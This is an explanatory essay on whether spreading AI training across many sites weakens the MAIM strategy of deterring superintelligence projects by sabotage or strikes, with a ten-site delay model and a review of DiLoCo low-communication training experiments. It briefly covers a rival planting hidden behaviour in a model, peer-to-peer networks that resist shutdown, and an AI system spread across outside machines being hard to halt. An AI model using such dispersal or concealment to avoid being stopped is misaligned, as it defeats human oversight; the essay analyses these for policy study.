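# Distributed AI training as a counter to deterrence by strikes

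## What deterrence by strikes assumes about AI training

Strike-based deterrence, in the debate over advanced AI, means discouraging a state from building dangerous AI by threatening to damage the data centres it needs. These are warehouses full of specialised chips, and the largest draw as much electricity as a small city. Distributed training means training one AI model across several distant sites at once. Companies adopted it mainly because single sites were running short of power, but it could also weaken deterrence, since a state that trains across many sites may have no single building whose loss would stop it. How much it weakens deterrence depends partly on strategy and partly on the engineering question of how much slower training becomes, or how much worse its results are, when it is spread across sites.

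### The MAIM proposal

The best-known version of the threat is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a blunter proposal in a 2023 article, calling for a treaty to halt frontier AI development, with members willing to bomb a rogue data centre. That article is the starting point of *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

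MAIM is meant to deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why rivals would try to stop such a bid. A state with superintelligence might develop new weapons fast enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and other states could not rely on its promise not to. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as well as its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and each generation engineers the next. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act.

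MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM a rival wrecks an AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Critics doubt that the threat would work as reliably as the nuclear one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that preemption requires neither a retaliatory strike nor proof of who did the damage.

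Most of the measures in the proposal stop short of physical attack. According to a summary in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, they start with espionage, insiders who tamper with a model or its training data, and hackers who quietly degrade a run so that the finished system performs poorly. Training is hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which makes sabotage harder to detect. If these measures fail, a state may turn to open cyberattacks on chip cooling or nearby power plants. Physical attack on the data centres comes last, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought it "likely unnecessary".

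*Superintelligence Strategy* also advises states to build their data centres in remote places, so that an attack would harm fewer bystanders, and to let rivals see enough to tell a destabilising project from a facility that serves consumers. If necessary, rivals could rely on inspections in which AI systems check compliance without revealing code. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could read as a drastic escalation. This advice is odd by ordinary military standards, because a government that followed all of it would deliberately leave its most valuable facilities exposed, to keep the threat against them credible and any attack limited. Spreading a training run over many sites to outlast an attack would be a form of hardening, and presumably a provocative one.

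### Four assumptions about the target

MAIM has the same physical requirements as counterproliferation, which is action by a state to stop or delay another's weapons programme, including sabotage and air strikes. It also has political requirements. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher, lists clear red lines that outsiders can monitor, the ability and will to carry out the threat, and an opponent who weighs potential losses as expected. It adds that if AI progress still needs large runs of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model trains on bulk data, those runs could be relatively easy to sabotage. According to MIRI, the central assumption is that outsiders can monitor and interrupt AI progress at some level, and that interrupting it prevents what would have come next.

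The assumption that an attacker can carry out a threat of physical attack includes four narrower ones: the attacker can find the target, the target is in one place or a few, weapons can damage it, and its owner would need a long time to replace it.

Large AI data centres are not hard to find at present. *AI data centers*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images and permits to track their construction, power demand and computing capacity. If private researchers can do this, an intelligence agency can do it better. But satellite images cannot show what a building is used for. By Epoch AI's definition, an AI data centre may be used for experiments, training or running finished models, and a strike meant to stop a training run has to hit the right one. Permits also tend to be available only in fairly open countries.

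On damage, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that their owners cannot easily put them underground. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged another in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged the structures and disrupted power, and that fire suppression then caused water damage. The sites had guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these could not stop a drone. The disruption to customers appeared at first to be local and limited, because Amazon generally arranges its services so that neighbouring data centres take over from a lost one. These were general cloud facilities, not training clusters, so the case is good evidence that data centres are fragile but only weak evidence about how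 dispersal would affect a training run.

Replacement was slow. Haranas reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) that about six months after the strikes, the Bahrain region was still effectively offline and AWS had given up on recovering data held only in one of its three UAE zones. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI sites take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

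A developer could also resume training without rebuilding if it had other chips elsewhere and a copy of the partly trained model. Slow replacement therefore matters much less if training is not concentrated in one place, so the four assumptions are not fully independent.

### How a training run works

A large AI model consists of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, called weights or parameters, which determine its output. A training run adjusts them in small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of data and compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would improve the model's predictions. The software then updates the weights and moves to the next batch. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in batches of up to 63 million tokens. Epoch AI's *How far can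 decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that this took about 235,000 updates.

In ordinary training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps must run in sequence, but the work within a step can be done in parallel. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients, an exchange called synchronisation, and all make the same update, as if one machine had processed the whole batch. Developers also split the model by layers (pipeline parallelism) or divide single matrix multiplications among chips (tensor parallelism). Data parallelism is the simplest of the three to spread across distant sites.

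How long a synchronisation takes depends on the connection's latency and bandwidth. Latency is the delay before a signal arrives. In optical fibre it is about 5 microseconds per kilometre, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, so a 1,000-kilometre link adds 5 milliseconds each way. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second, and it is by far the bigger problem over an ordinary internet connection. A home connection uploads at perhaps 60 megabits per second. At that rate, one synchronisation of a model the size of DeepSeek v3 would take about 8 days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

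Companies therefore prefer to pack chips together. Microsoft's Wisconsin data centre uses links of 800 gigabits per second, more than 13,000 times as fast as that home connection. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) explains that even within one building, racks in a conventional long hall are far enough apart to add latency, so the company built on two storeys and connected racks vertically as well. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the same approach in Atlanta, where liquid cooling allows about 140 kilowatts per rack and short cables improve bandwidth and reliability and lower cost. The design can join hundreds of thousands of chips in a single network.

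A single campus also has practical advantages. Every long-distance link can fail, and each additional site needs its own permits and workforce. Epoch AI also points out that a single campus is the safer choice if training methods change, because any method that works across several sites will also work at one, while a future method that needs heavy communication might work only at one. These reasons of cost and convenience explain why the target has been concentrated, but they don't show that it must be. Microsoft has already linked its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites with a dedicated fibre network because, it says, the largest jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility.

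A training run's progress can survive the destruction of its data centre, because developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the run's state from which training can resume. They can store these files anywhere. If a strike destroys the only site but a recent checkpoint survives elsewhere, the developer loses the chips, the building and the work since that checkpoint, but can resume training once it has other machines. If the run is spread across several sites and a strike destroys only some of them, the machines at the others survive too. However, ordinary data parallelism copes badly with the sudden loss of machines, because every copy of the model waits for the others at each synchronisation.

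### The efficiency penalty

A dispersed run needs extra time or computation to produce a model as good as one trained at a single site. This efficiency penalty has two parts, and reducing one tends to increase the other.

One part is time lost to communication. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give a worked example. Suppose a batch takes 4 seconds to process. If synchronisation takes 1 second, the chips stand idle for 20% of the run. Over the public internet synchronisation might take 60 seconds, and then the chips do useful work for only 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time. In general, if a step takes t seconds, a synchronisation takes s seconds and the sites synchronise once every H steps, the useful share of time is

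Ht / (Ht + s).

In the internet example, increasing H from 1 to 500 raises the share from 6.25% to just over 97%, with one exchange about every 33 minutes. Developers can raise it further by overlapping the exchange with the computation.

The other part is the learning lost when copies of the model synchronise less often. Between exchanges, each copy trains on different data and drifts from the others. Averaging the drifted copies is not equivalent to having one machine process all the data, and naive averaging produces a much worse model. Better methods shrink the loss, but it tends to grow with the number of copies. Epoch AI interprets one set of experiments as showing that going from one copy to eight sets training back as much as cutting the run's computation by a factor of 1.5. Kryś and colleagues cite the same experiments for settings in which infrequent synchronisation beat the ordinary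 method, so it would be rash to rely on any single figure for the loss.

The two parts multiply, so a dispersed run that needs L times the computation to reach the same quality takes about L × (1 + s/Ht) times as long on the same chips. In the internet example with H at 500, if L is 1.5, a 100-day run would take about 155 days. A company with a choice would consider that very wasteful. A government that expected an air strike might accept the delay, unless its rival was training at a single site and avoiding it. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly say that defending against sabotage would trade off heavily with competitiveness. On that view, the threat has some effect before anyone attacks, because it pushes the other side into a slower way of training.

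### Ways to disperse a run

Low-communication training uses software to reduce the amount of data that sites must exchange. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each site updates its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, then a second procedure merges the changes from all sites into a shared model. In DeMo, sites exchange updates as often as in standard training, but the updates are much smaller.

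A geographically split cluster connects a few large sites by dedicated fibre, with enough bandwidth to synchronise them at every training step, so it loses little or no learning. Microsoft's network is of this type.

Many mid-sized data centres, each drawing roughly tens to a few hundred megawatts, could replace a few gigawatt campuses. Epoch AI proposes building sites of a few hundred megawatts near power plants with spare capacity, because utilities are reluctant to commit several gigawatts to one customer in one place.

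The remaining option is for a developer to rent all its hardware and divide a run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a modest job. Kryś and colleagues discuss this as "compute structuring," a way to evade laws that apply above a certain amount of computation. Data volumes and network addresses might reveal such a run, but probably only if the cloud companies shared information with each other.

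A developer can combine these options. A low-communication method still needs chips, and it makes rented or mid-sized sites more practical because it works over poorer network links.

Deterrence also depends on who runs the sites. Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the computing power without central coordination. They class INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained with contributors over the internet, as decentralised, though they acknowledge that no project has yet removed central control entirely. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both, so a claim about a dozen corporate campuses can be mistaken for one about thousands of volunteers. A state's bid for dominance would almost certainly be distributed. It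 would have a chain of command, and a rival could target its staff and control systems even if there were too many buildings to bomb.

### Surviving a strike and hiding from one

Dispersal could defeat an attacker in two ways that are easily confused. It could give a project survivability, the ability to continue after losing some of its sites, which would undermine the assumption that training is concentrated. It could also provide concealment by keeping rivals from finding or identifying the sites, which would undermine the assumption that the attacker can find the target.

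A project that can survive the loss of some sites is not necessarily hard to detect, and the reverse is also true. Twenty large campuses on a private fibre network might keep training after the loss of three, but they would be easy to find. Epoch AI considers computing power easy to track both in a few massive data centres and in many smaller but still large ones with dedicated links. A run on rented machines at two cloud sites could be nearly undetectable and still stop if one site were destroyed. Low-communication methods help with both problems, since a site that works alone for half an hour depends less on the others and sends less traffic that could reveal the run. During the INTELLECT-1 run, contributors synchronised only every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues note that a developer could lengthen or vary such intervals to make the traffic pattern harder to recognise.

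Survivability in this sense also does not protect against the quieter measures that come before bombing in MAIM. Synchronisation combines the updates from every site into one model, so a corrupted update from a single site could reach all the copies. Each additional site gives an insider or a hacker another way in.

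## Arguments over whether dispersal defeats a strike

Most published criticism of MAIM mentions dispersal but rarely discusses it for more than a paragraph. It usually appears in a list of reasons an attack might fail, alongside buried data centres and better cyber defences. Some critics mean that a dispersed project would survive an attack, while others mean that the attacker would not know where to aim.

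### Stopping a project or only slowing it

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven conditions that they think made nuclear deterrence reliable. Dispersal is relevant to two of them. The first is that each side can see a nuclear attack coming. They judge that AI fails this test, partly because distributed computing or concealed data centres might let a state develop advanced AI in relative secrecy. The second is that a retaliatory strike will almost certainly succeed. They doubt that an attack on an AI project would be as dependable, because its owner could rebuild or move training to another facility, and because cloud computing, decentralised training and better algorithms are making AI less dependent on particular buildings. They rate this second condition as uncertain rather than failed, which seems right because they give no figures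 for how many sites a training run could use or how much dispersal would slow it down.

David Abecassis wrote *Refining MAIM* for a MIRI series whose authors speak for themselves and not for the institute. Abecassis writes that MAIM relies on deterrence by denial, which discourages an action by making it likely to fail, rather than deterrence by punishment, which threatens penalties beyond the action itself. An attacker therefore has to disable enough hardware to make the project fail. Abecassis doubts that a cyberattack could reach enough of it if the chips are of different types and different organisations run them. As a precedent, Abecassis cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The owner of a dispersed AI project might notice an attack early and stop it by switching off the power.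 An attacker would also struggle to hit enough sites with conventional weapons, and Abecassis concludes that sabotage would probably slow a project without ending it.

Abecassis also draws on personal experience of tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down but kept going. Abecassis had not yet seen even physical strikes halt development in these games, but acknowledged that the sample was limited. The evidence is also weak because the organisers largely decide how much damage a strike does.

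Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence can slow AI progress for a while but cannot halt it permanently. Attacks on data centres don't stop people from designing better chips and algorithms, including better methods for distributed training. Eventually, they argue, developers will be able to surpass today's most advanced models without big data centres. MAIM's defenders accept much of this. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

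How much the argument matters depends on what makes a project dangerous. If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, dispersed training will probably reach it eventually. If the danger comes from one state's lead over others, a dispersed project has to keep up with rivals who may still be training on concentrated hardware. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to stay ahead because they own far more chips and can adopt any useful method that smaller developers invent.

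### Finding the sites

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, considers what happens if states misread each other's progress. A state that misses a real breakthrough may lose its chance to act, while one that sees a nonexistent breakthrough may attack a harmless project. For instance, the United States might notice China stockpiling chips and mistake a national cloud computing scheme for a bid for superintelligence. Arnold expects decentralised development to make both errors more likely. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several work sites, and intelligence services would have to watch them all. This argument mainly concerns research organisations, and it would hold even if every laboratory trained its models in one building.

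*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a large training run that needs 100,000 H100s, a type of NVIDIA chip, which a developer might split across 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Inspectors who looked only for sites with 100,000 chips would miss the run, so they would have to monitor much smaller facilities. Under the MAIM proposal, according to Arnold, AI-assisted inspections would help once development needs less centralisation. Arnold objects that the tools for this don't exist yet and may come too late.

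In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call the fear of losing track of computing power overstated. Only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier training run, even one spread across several locations. Each site would still be too big to hide. If a developer made the sites small enough to hide, it would need large, visible construction projects to lay fibre between them. Governments could also track chip purchases and ask cloud companies who is renting large amounts of computing power.

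Some of this evidence is available only to a government dealing with companies on its own territory. A foreign intelligence service can photograph a building site from orbit, but it can't order a cloud company to hand over customer records. The article is therefore better evidence that governments could regulate dispersed training than that a rival could target it. It also provides little evidence about survivability, since a dozen companies with well-known campuses would be easy to list but could still be too many to bomb. Transformer adds that the situation could change if reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, becomes a bigger part of training. Reinforcement learning requires fewer exchanges between chips, so developers could manage with smaller sites and less fibre.

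Kryś and colleagues raise a related worry about "shutdownability", the ability to halt the training or use of a dangerous model. They worry most about peer-to-peer networks, in which the contributors' machines coordinate directly with no server or company in charge. If one machine fails, the others reorganise and accept a replacement, so there is no obvious place to intervene. A government project would have a chain of command, so their warning applies more to volunteer networks than to the rivals MAIM is meant to deter.

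### A ten-site example

None of these writers works out how long a delay would be. A simple case gives an idea of the scale.

Suppose a training run would take 100 days at one large site. Its owner divides the same chips equally among ten sites, and coordination between the sites lowers efficiency to 90%, so the run now takes 100 / 0.9, or about 111 days. Halfway through, around day 56, an attack destroys three sites. The second half would have taken another 56 days with all ten sites, but with seven it takes 10/7 as long, or 79 days. The run ends at about day 135, 24 days later than it would have without the attack.

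In general, if R days of work remain with all N sites running, and an attack destroys k of them, the delay is

R × k / (N − k).

For an attack halfway through the ten-site run, the formula gives these results:

| Sites destroyed | Delay in days | Run ends on day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 117 |
| 3 | 24 | 135 |
| 5 | 56 | 167 |
| 7 | 130 | 241 |
| 8 | 222 | 333 |
| 9 | 500 | 611 |

Losing the first few sites delays the run very little. To delay it by a year, the attacker has to destroy nine of the ten sites, because destroying eight delays it by only about seven months. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, uses a lower threshold and counts a campaign of attacks as significant if it delays American AI development by at least six months, which here would still require destroying eight sites. The delay depends on the share of the chips destroyed. A one-year delay requires destroying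 about 87% of them, however many sites they occupy, so with 20 equal sites the attacker would have to hit 18.

The delay also depends on when the strike happens. Destroying eight sites on the first day of the run would be enough to delay it by a year, but destroying nine with ten days of work left would delay it by only 90 days. This is a problem for a state that wants to be sure before it attacks, since it will probably know most about a run near the end, when a partial strike achieves least.

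Dispersal adds 11 days to a 100-day training run even if nobody attacks, so it works like an insurance premium. Suppose a strike on a single large site would cause a delay of 650 days, a little less than the time Epoch AI gives for building one of the largest campuses. If a strike on a dispersed network would instead destroy three of its ten sites, dispersal saves the owner time on average whenever the owner puts the chance of a strike above about 2%. If poor connections stretched the run to 155 days, that threshold would rise to about 9%. A government that took MAIM seriously might well accept either delay, but a company competing for customers probably would not.

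### Where the example could fail

The example assumes that the owner has copied recent checkpoints to a place the attacker does not hit, that the surviving sites can continue without the lost ones, and that nobody replaces what the attack destroyed.

If the only checkpoints were at the destroyed sites, the seven remaining sites would have to restart training from the beginning. They would finish around day 214, a delay of 103 days instead of 24. Such a loss is unlikely under data parallelism, because every site holds a full copy of the weights. The risk is greater if the developer has divided the model's layers among the sites, because each site then holds only part of the model.

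The surviving sites' ability to continue training matters more. If engineers need two weeks to restart the run, the delay from losing three sites rises to 38 days. If the run needs every site, one successful strike stops it until the owner finds a replacement, and dispersal has made the run easier to stop by giving the attacker ten targets to choose from. Developers can test for this weakness by switching machines off, but sites that share a power supply, a fibre route or a control system could still fail together.

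Replacing destroyed sites greatly shortens the delay. If the owner brings in three equivalent sites after 30 days, perhaps by taking chips from commercial services, the run finishes only nine days late. An owner that lost nine sites and replaced them all within six months would lose about 160 days rather than 500. But the attacker can also strike again, and destroying three more sites 30 days after the first strike would raise the total delay to 61 days if the owner replaced none.

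The sites may also differ in size. If one holds half the chips and nine small ones share the rest, a single strike on the largest delays training by 56 days, as much as losing five of ten equal sites. A developer that advertised ten such sites would have much less protection than one with ten equal sites.

The attacker also needs to know where the sites are. Suppose it has a 20% chance of identifying each site, and finding one doesn't help it find another. It then has an 89% chance of finding at least one of the ten, but only about four chances in a million of finding the nine it needs for a one-year delay. Even with a 90% chance for each site, it would find nine or more only 74% of the time. Dispersal can therefore make a project easier to discover but harder to destroy. In practice, finding one site might well lead to others, because they share staff, suppliers and network links, so these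 figures probably understate the attacker's chances.

### A larger and more dangerous attack

A government might hope to pass off a strike on one remote campus as a limited act, but it could hardly do so after hitting nine sites across a rival's territory. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack as more aggressive than the attacker intended. Wildeford and Delaney point out that even a cyberattack could be dangerous, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons.

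*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, makes the strongest claim about the number of targets. It restates an argument Mazarr first made with two RAND colleagues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so is not credible. "Hundreds" seems to describe a country's whole AI sector. A state that wanted to stop one training run might need to hit only a few buildings, and today perhaps one. The argument is therefore convincing about a threat to destroy a national AI programme, but less so about a threat to interrupt a particular project.

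Sites abroad would complicate the attacker's decision further. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), lists redundancy among allies as one way to make attacks less likely to succeed. To destroy such a project, the attacker would have to strike several countries and risk war with all of them. But an ally may be closer to the attacker or have weaker air defences. The Amazon data centres that Iran hit in March 2026 were in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards followed the strikes with a list of dozens more facilities run by American companies. Before these strikes, Wildeford and Delaney described missile attacks on data centres as beyond the pale. That is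 less true now, although Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop a training run.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI projects became highly resistant to hackers and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. They imagine a state that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. The more sites of uncertain purpose there are, the more chances a state has to make this mistake.

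Strategists disagree about whether states should disperse their AI projects. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing, hardening and defending AI infrastructure so that no rival could expect a first strike to work. In this view, the nuclear peace of the Cold War depended on both sides having forces that could survive an attack, so MAIM is wrong to base stability on vulnerability. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War and want the United States to make its AI sector more resilient.

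Hendrycks and Khoja see such protection as a warning sign. They argue that a state that hardened its AI development while refusing demands for transparency would confirm its hostile intentions and could justify a stronger response. Unsigned comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article also defend MAIM. They describe dispersal as one of several attractive ways to subvert it, but suggest that states that value stability might agree to keep their computing power centralised. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce. Companies have commercial reasons to build in several places, chiefly a shortage of electricity, so a rival could not easily tell whether a network of sites was meant to evade strikes.

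The nuclear comparison has a weakness that favours Hendrycks and Khoja. A missile that survives an attack does nothing unless someone launches it, while a training run that survives continues towards the result that rivals fear. Mazarr answers that no single run will be decisive, because superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If that forecast is correct, rivals have little reason to panic about protected projects. But if one project could give its owner lasting dominance, making it invulnerable might provoke rivals to attack while the sites were still under construction.

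### Means other than strikes

Dispersal makes bombing more expensive but does much less against some other forms of interference. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller explains that most defensive measures raise the owner's costs and reduce efficiency before any attack happens, and that they may achieve little if the attacker can choose a remaining weak point. Denial also works best when attacks are costly, because a rival may make an attempt that costs almost nothing even if it has only a tiny chance of success.

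Software is one such weak point. Ten sites working on one model have to run compatible programs and accept each other's updates, so a hacker who found a flaw in the shared software could affect all of them at once. Using different hardware and operators would give some protection, which is Abecassis's point about coverage, but it would probably also make the run harder to coordinate. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier checkpoint, so Abecassis expects them to notice and recover from many kinds of interference anyway. Even a cyberattack that matched Stuxnet's 11% by permanently disabling that share of the chips halfway through the ten-site run would delay it by only a week.

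Delaney warns that a rival might plant hidden behaviour in a model, or falsely claim to have done so, and make the owner afraid to use it for military purposes. More sites or spare computing power would not help, because the owner would need some way to show that the model was sound.

Mueller notes that preventive action could focus on people, from researchers to investors, as well as buildings. A project can spread its chips over ten sites much more easily than it can find backups for the few people who understand the whole training run.

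Restricting the supply of chips works more slowly. It cannot stop a run on hardware that the owner already has, but it limits replacements after an attack and makes the next project smaller. Kryś and colleagues stress that training with less communication doesn't reduce the need for computing power, and they expect export controls to remain useful. Dispersal slightly increases that need. At 90% efficiency, the owner in the example would need about 11% more chips to finish in 100 days.

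*AI Sovereignty* (2026) adds that a foreign state could target public opinion. Many communities already resent data centres and the electricity and water projects that serve them, and information campaigns could increase that resentment. A developer with ten sites needs the consent of more communities than a developer with one, but loses only part of its capacity if one town refuses. Such campaigns would do little to interrupt a training run in progress, and would work best in countries where local opposition can block construction.

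Covert methods can also make threats of retaliation less convincing. A government would know if someone had bombed its data centre, but Mueller notes that it might not be able to tell who was behind a cyberattack or an act of sabotage. Dispersal could therefore push rivals from open force towards covert interference. That might reduce the risk of sudden war, but both governments would have more reason to suspect sabotage whenever a training run went wrong.

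### One run or a whole AI programme

The target in the ten-site example is a single training run. Hendrycks and Khoja are more concerned with an intelligence recursion. That would include new training runs, but much of the work would be finished models writing code and running experiments. Separate copies of a model can do many of these tasks without constant contact, so developers could spread the copies over many sites with little loss of efficiency.

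This makes a recursion harder to stop by force than a training run. An attacker couldn't rely on breaking the connections between sites, and would have to destroy a large share of the programme's computing power. Mazarr's estimate of hundreds of targets is more reasonable in this case. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers a more extreme case, an AI system that has spread widely across personal computers and other machines outside data centres, and concludes that shutting it down would be much harder.

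The attacker also has to act before the owner can copy the finished model. While training is under way, destroying enough chips delays the result. Once training ends, the owner can store the weights in many places and run them on any suitable machines that remain. An attacker that waits for clear proof of a dangerous capability may therefore achieve little by bombing the buildings it had targeted. If it attacks earlier, it has to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

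A state might have the more modest aim of keeping its rival from getting too far ahead. Delaney argues that the gap between the United States and China matters more than any fixed threshold for superintelligence. When Wildeford and Delaney wrote, they estimated that China was about six months behind. If a run like the one in the example were the source of the American lead, destroying three sites would reduce that lead by 24 days, while destroying eight would eliminate it. The attacker would gain something from the smaller strike even though the run survived, but it would risk a war to do so.

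## Experiments on training with infrequent communication

The ten-site example assumed that coordination between sites would lower efficiency to 90%. Most of the evidence for that figure comes from controlled experiments on fairly small language models. Researchers train the same model twice on the same amount of text, once with constant communication between chips and once with very little, and compare how well the two versions predict text that neither has seen. The "sites" are often groups of chips in an ordinary cluster, and the researchers calculate separately how long the exchanges would take on a slower network. The experiments therefore give good evidence of how much learning is lost, but much less about what goes wrong when real sites are hundreds of kilometres apart.

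### How DiLoCo works

Nearly all of this work builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It uses two optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into changes in the weights. The inner optimiser runs at every site on every step, while the outer optimiser runs only when the sites exchange results.

A round begins with identical weights at every site. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. The inner optimiser is usually AdamW, a standard choice for language models, which sets the size of each weight's step based on the size of its recent gradients. After H steps, each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. Researchers call this difference, which has one number per weight, an outer gradient because the outer optimiser treats it like a gradient.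 The sites average their outer gradients, the outer optimiser uses the average to update the shared weights, and every site starts the next round from the updated weights.

Let θ be the shared weights at the start of a round and θₘ the weights at site m after its H steps. The update is then

Δ = the average over all sites of (θ − θₘ)

v ← βv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + βv).

Here η sets the size of the outer step, v is a running total of past changes, and β, often 0.9, sets how slowly that total fades. If β is 0 and η is 1, the new shared weights are simply the average of the sites' weights. The running total, a technique known as Nesterov momentum, moves the weights further in directions that stay consistent from round to round. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a 512-million-parameter model in eight copies and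 got a final loss of 2.76 with momentum and 2.87 without it. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better.

Communicating less often reduces the time machines spend idle. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is 160 billion bits, which take 16 seconds to send over a link of 10 gigabits per second. Suppose a training step takes 5 seconds. If the sites exchange after every step, the machines are idle for 16 of every 21 seconds, or 76% of the time. If they exchange after every 500 steps, they train for about 42 minutes between 16-second waits and are idle for less than 1% of the time. Many later experiments used an interval of only 30 steps, which would leave the machines in this example idle for about 10% of the time.

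DiLoCo does not shrink the model, so every site needs enough chips to hold and train a complete copy. In its basic form, it needs about two-thirds more memory than ordinary data parallelism because each site also stores the old shared weights and the running total.

### The first experiments

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) reported the original experiments in *DiLoCo*. They mainly used a model with 150 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then divided the work among eight copies that exchanged results every 500 steps for 128 rounds. They measured perplexity, another way of expressing loss.

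DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02. Ordinary training with the same computation reached 15.30 when it used batches eight times as large, so DiLoCo did better while communicating 500 times less. Ordinary training did better than DiLoCo, reaching 14.72, when it spent that computation on eight times as many steps with the normal batch size, but this would take eight times as long.

Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 to 1,000 steps raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Giving each site a different kind of text also made little difference by the end of training.

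With randomly divided data, perplexity improved only slightly, from 15.08 with eight copies to 14.95 with 64. Each copy brought its own computation and data, so the 64-copy run used eight times as much of both. The test therefore did not show the effect of dividing the same work among more copies, which is what a developer with a fixed stock of chips would need to know.

### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but the traffic still comes in bursts. The links sit unused for most of a round, then every site sends an entire model's worth of changes while its machines wait. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes to address this in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*.

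In one experiment, researchers divided the model into fragments of three layers each and exchanged the fragments at different times, which lowered the peak load on the network. Each site continued training while a fragment was in transit and blended in the shared version when it arrived. The sites sent the changes to each fragment at 4 bits per number but did the arithmetic at full precision.

The comparison with the most training data used a model with 1 billion parameters and 250 billion tokens of text. Ordinary training and Streaming DiLoCo both ended with a loss of 2.45, but ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11. According to the team's simulation, ordinary training over a link of 1 gigabit per second would have taken 1,097 hours, against 8.75 for Streaming DiLoCo and 6.75 for a perfect network. In the simulation of a model with 100 billion parameters,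 Streaming DiLoCo needed at most about 5 gigabits per second to keep chips busy 95% of the time, while ordinary training needed about 300. The fragments also reduced the extra memory to about 2% for a model of that size, because a site can keep most of the additional data in cheaper memory.

The researchers called this a step towards a "distributed free lunch". But their main experiments used only two copies, and they said the most pressing remaining problem was using more copies efficiently for the same amount of training data.

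Later work suggests that continuing to train during an exchange can easily go wrong. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an attempt to overlap training and communication without dividing the model into fragments. At 1.5 billion parameters, training broke down after roughly 900 steps with one group of settings and 500 with another, so the fragments seem to be essential to stability. *LACCO* (2026) compares several ways of overlapping on a model of 134 million parameters. One of them, in which each copy relies on its own changes until the average arrives, was almost as good as standard DiLoCo with two copies, but with 16 copies its loss was 3.445, against 3.143 for standard DiLoCo. The paper's new method stayed within 1% of standard DiLoCo throughout.

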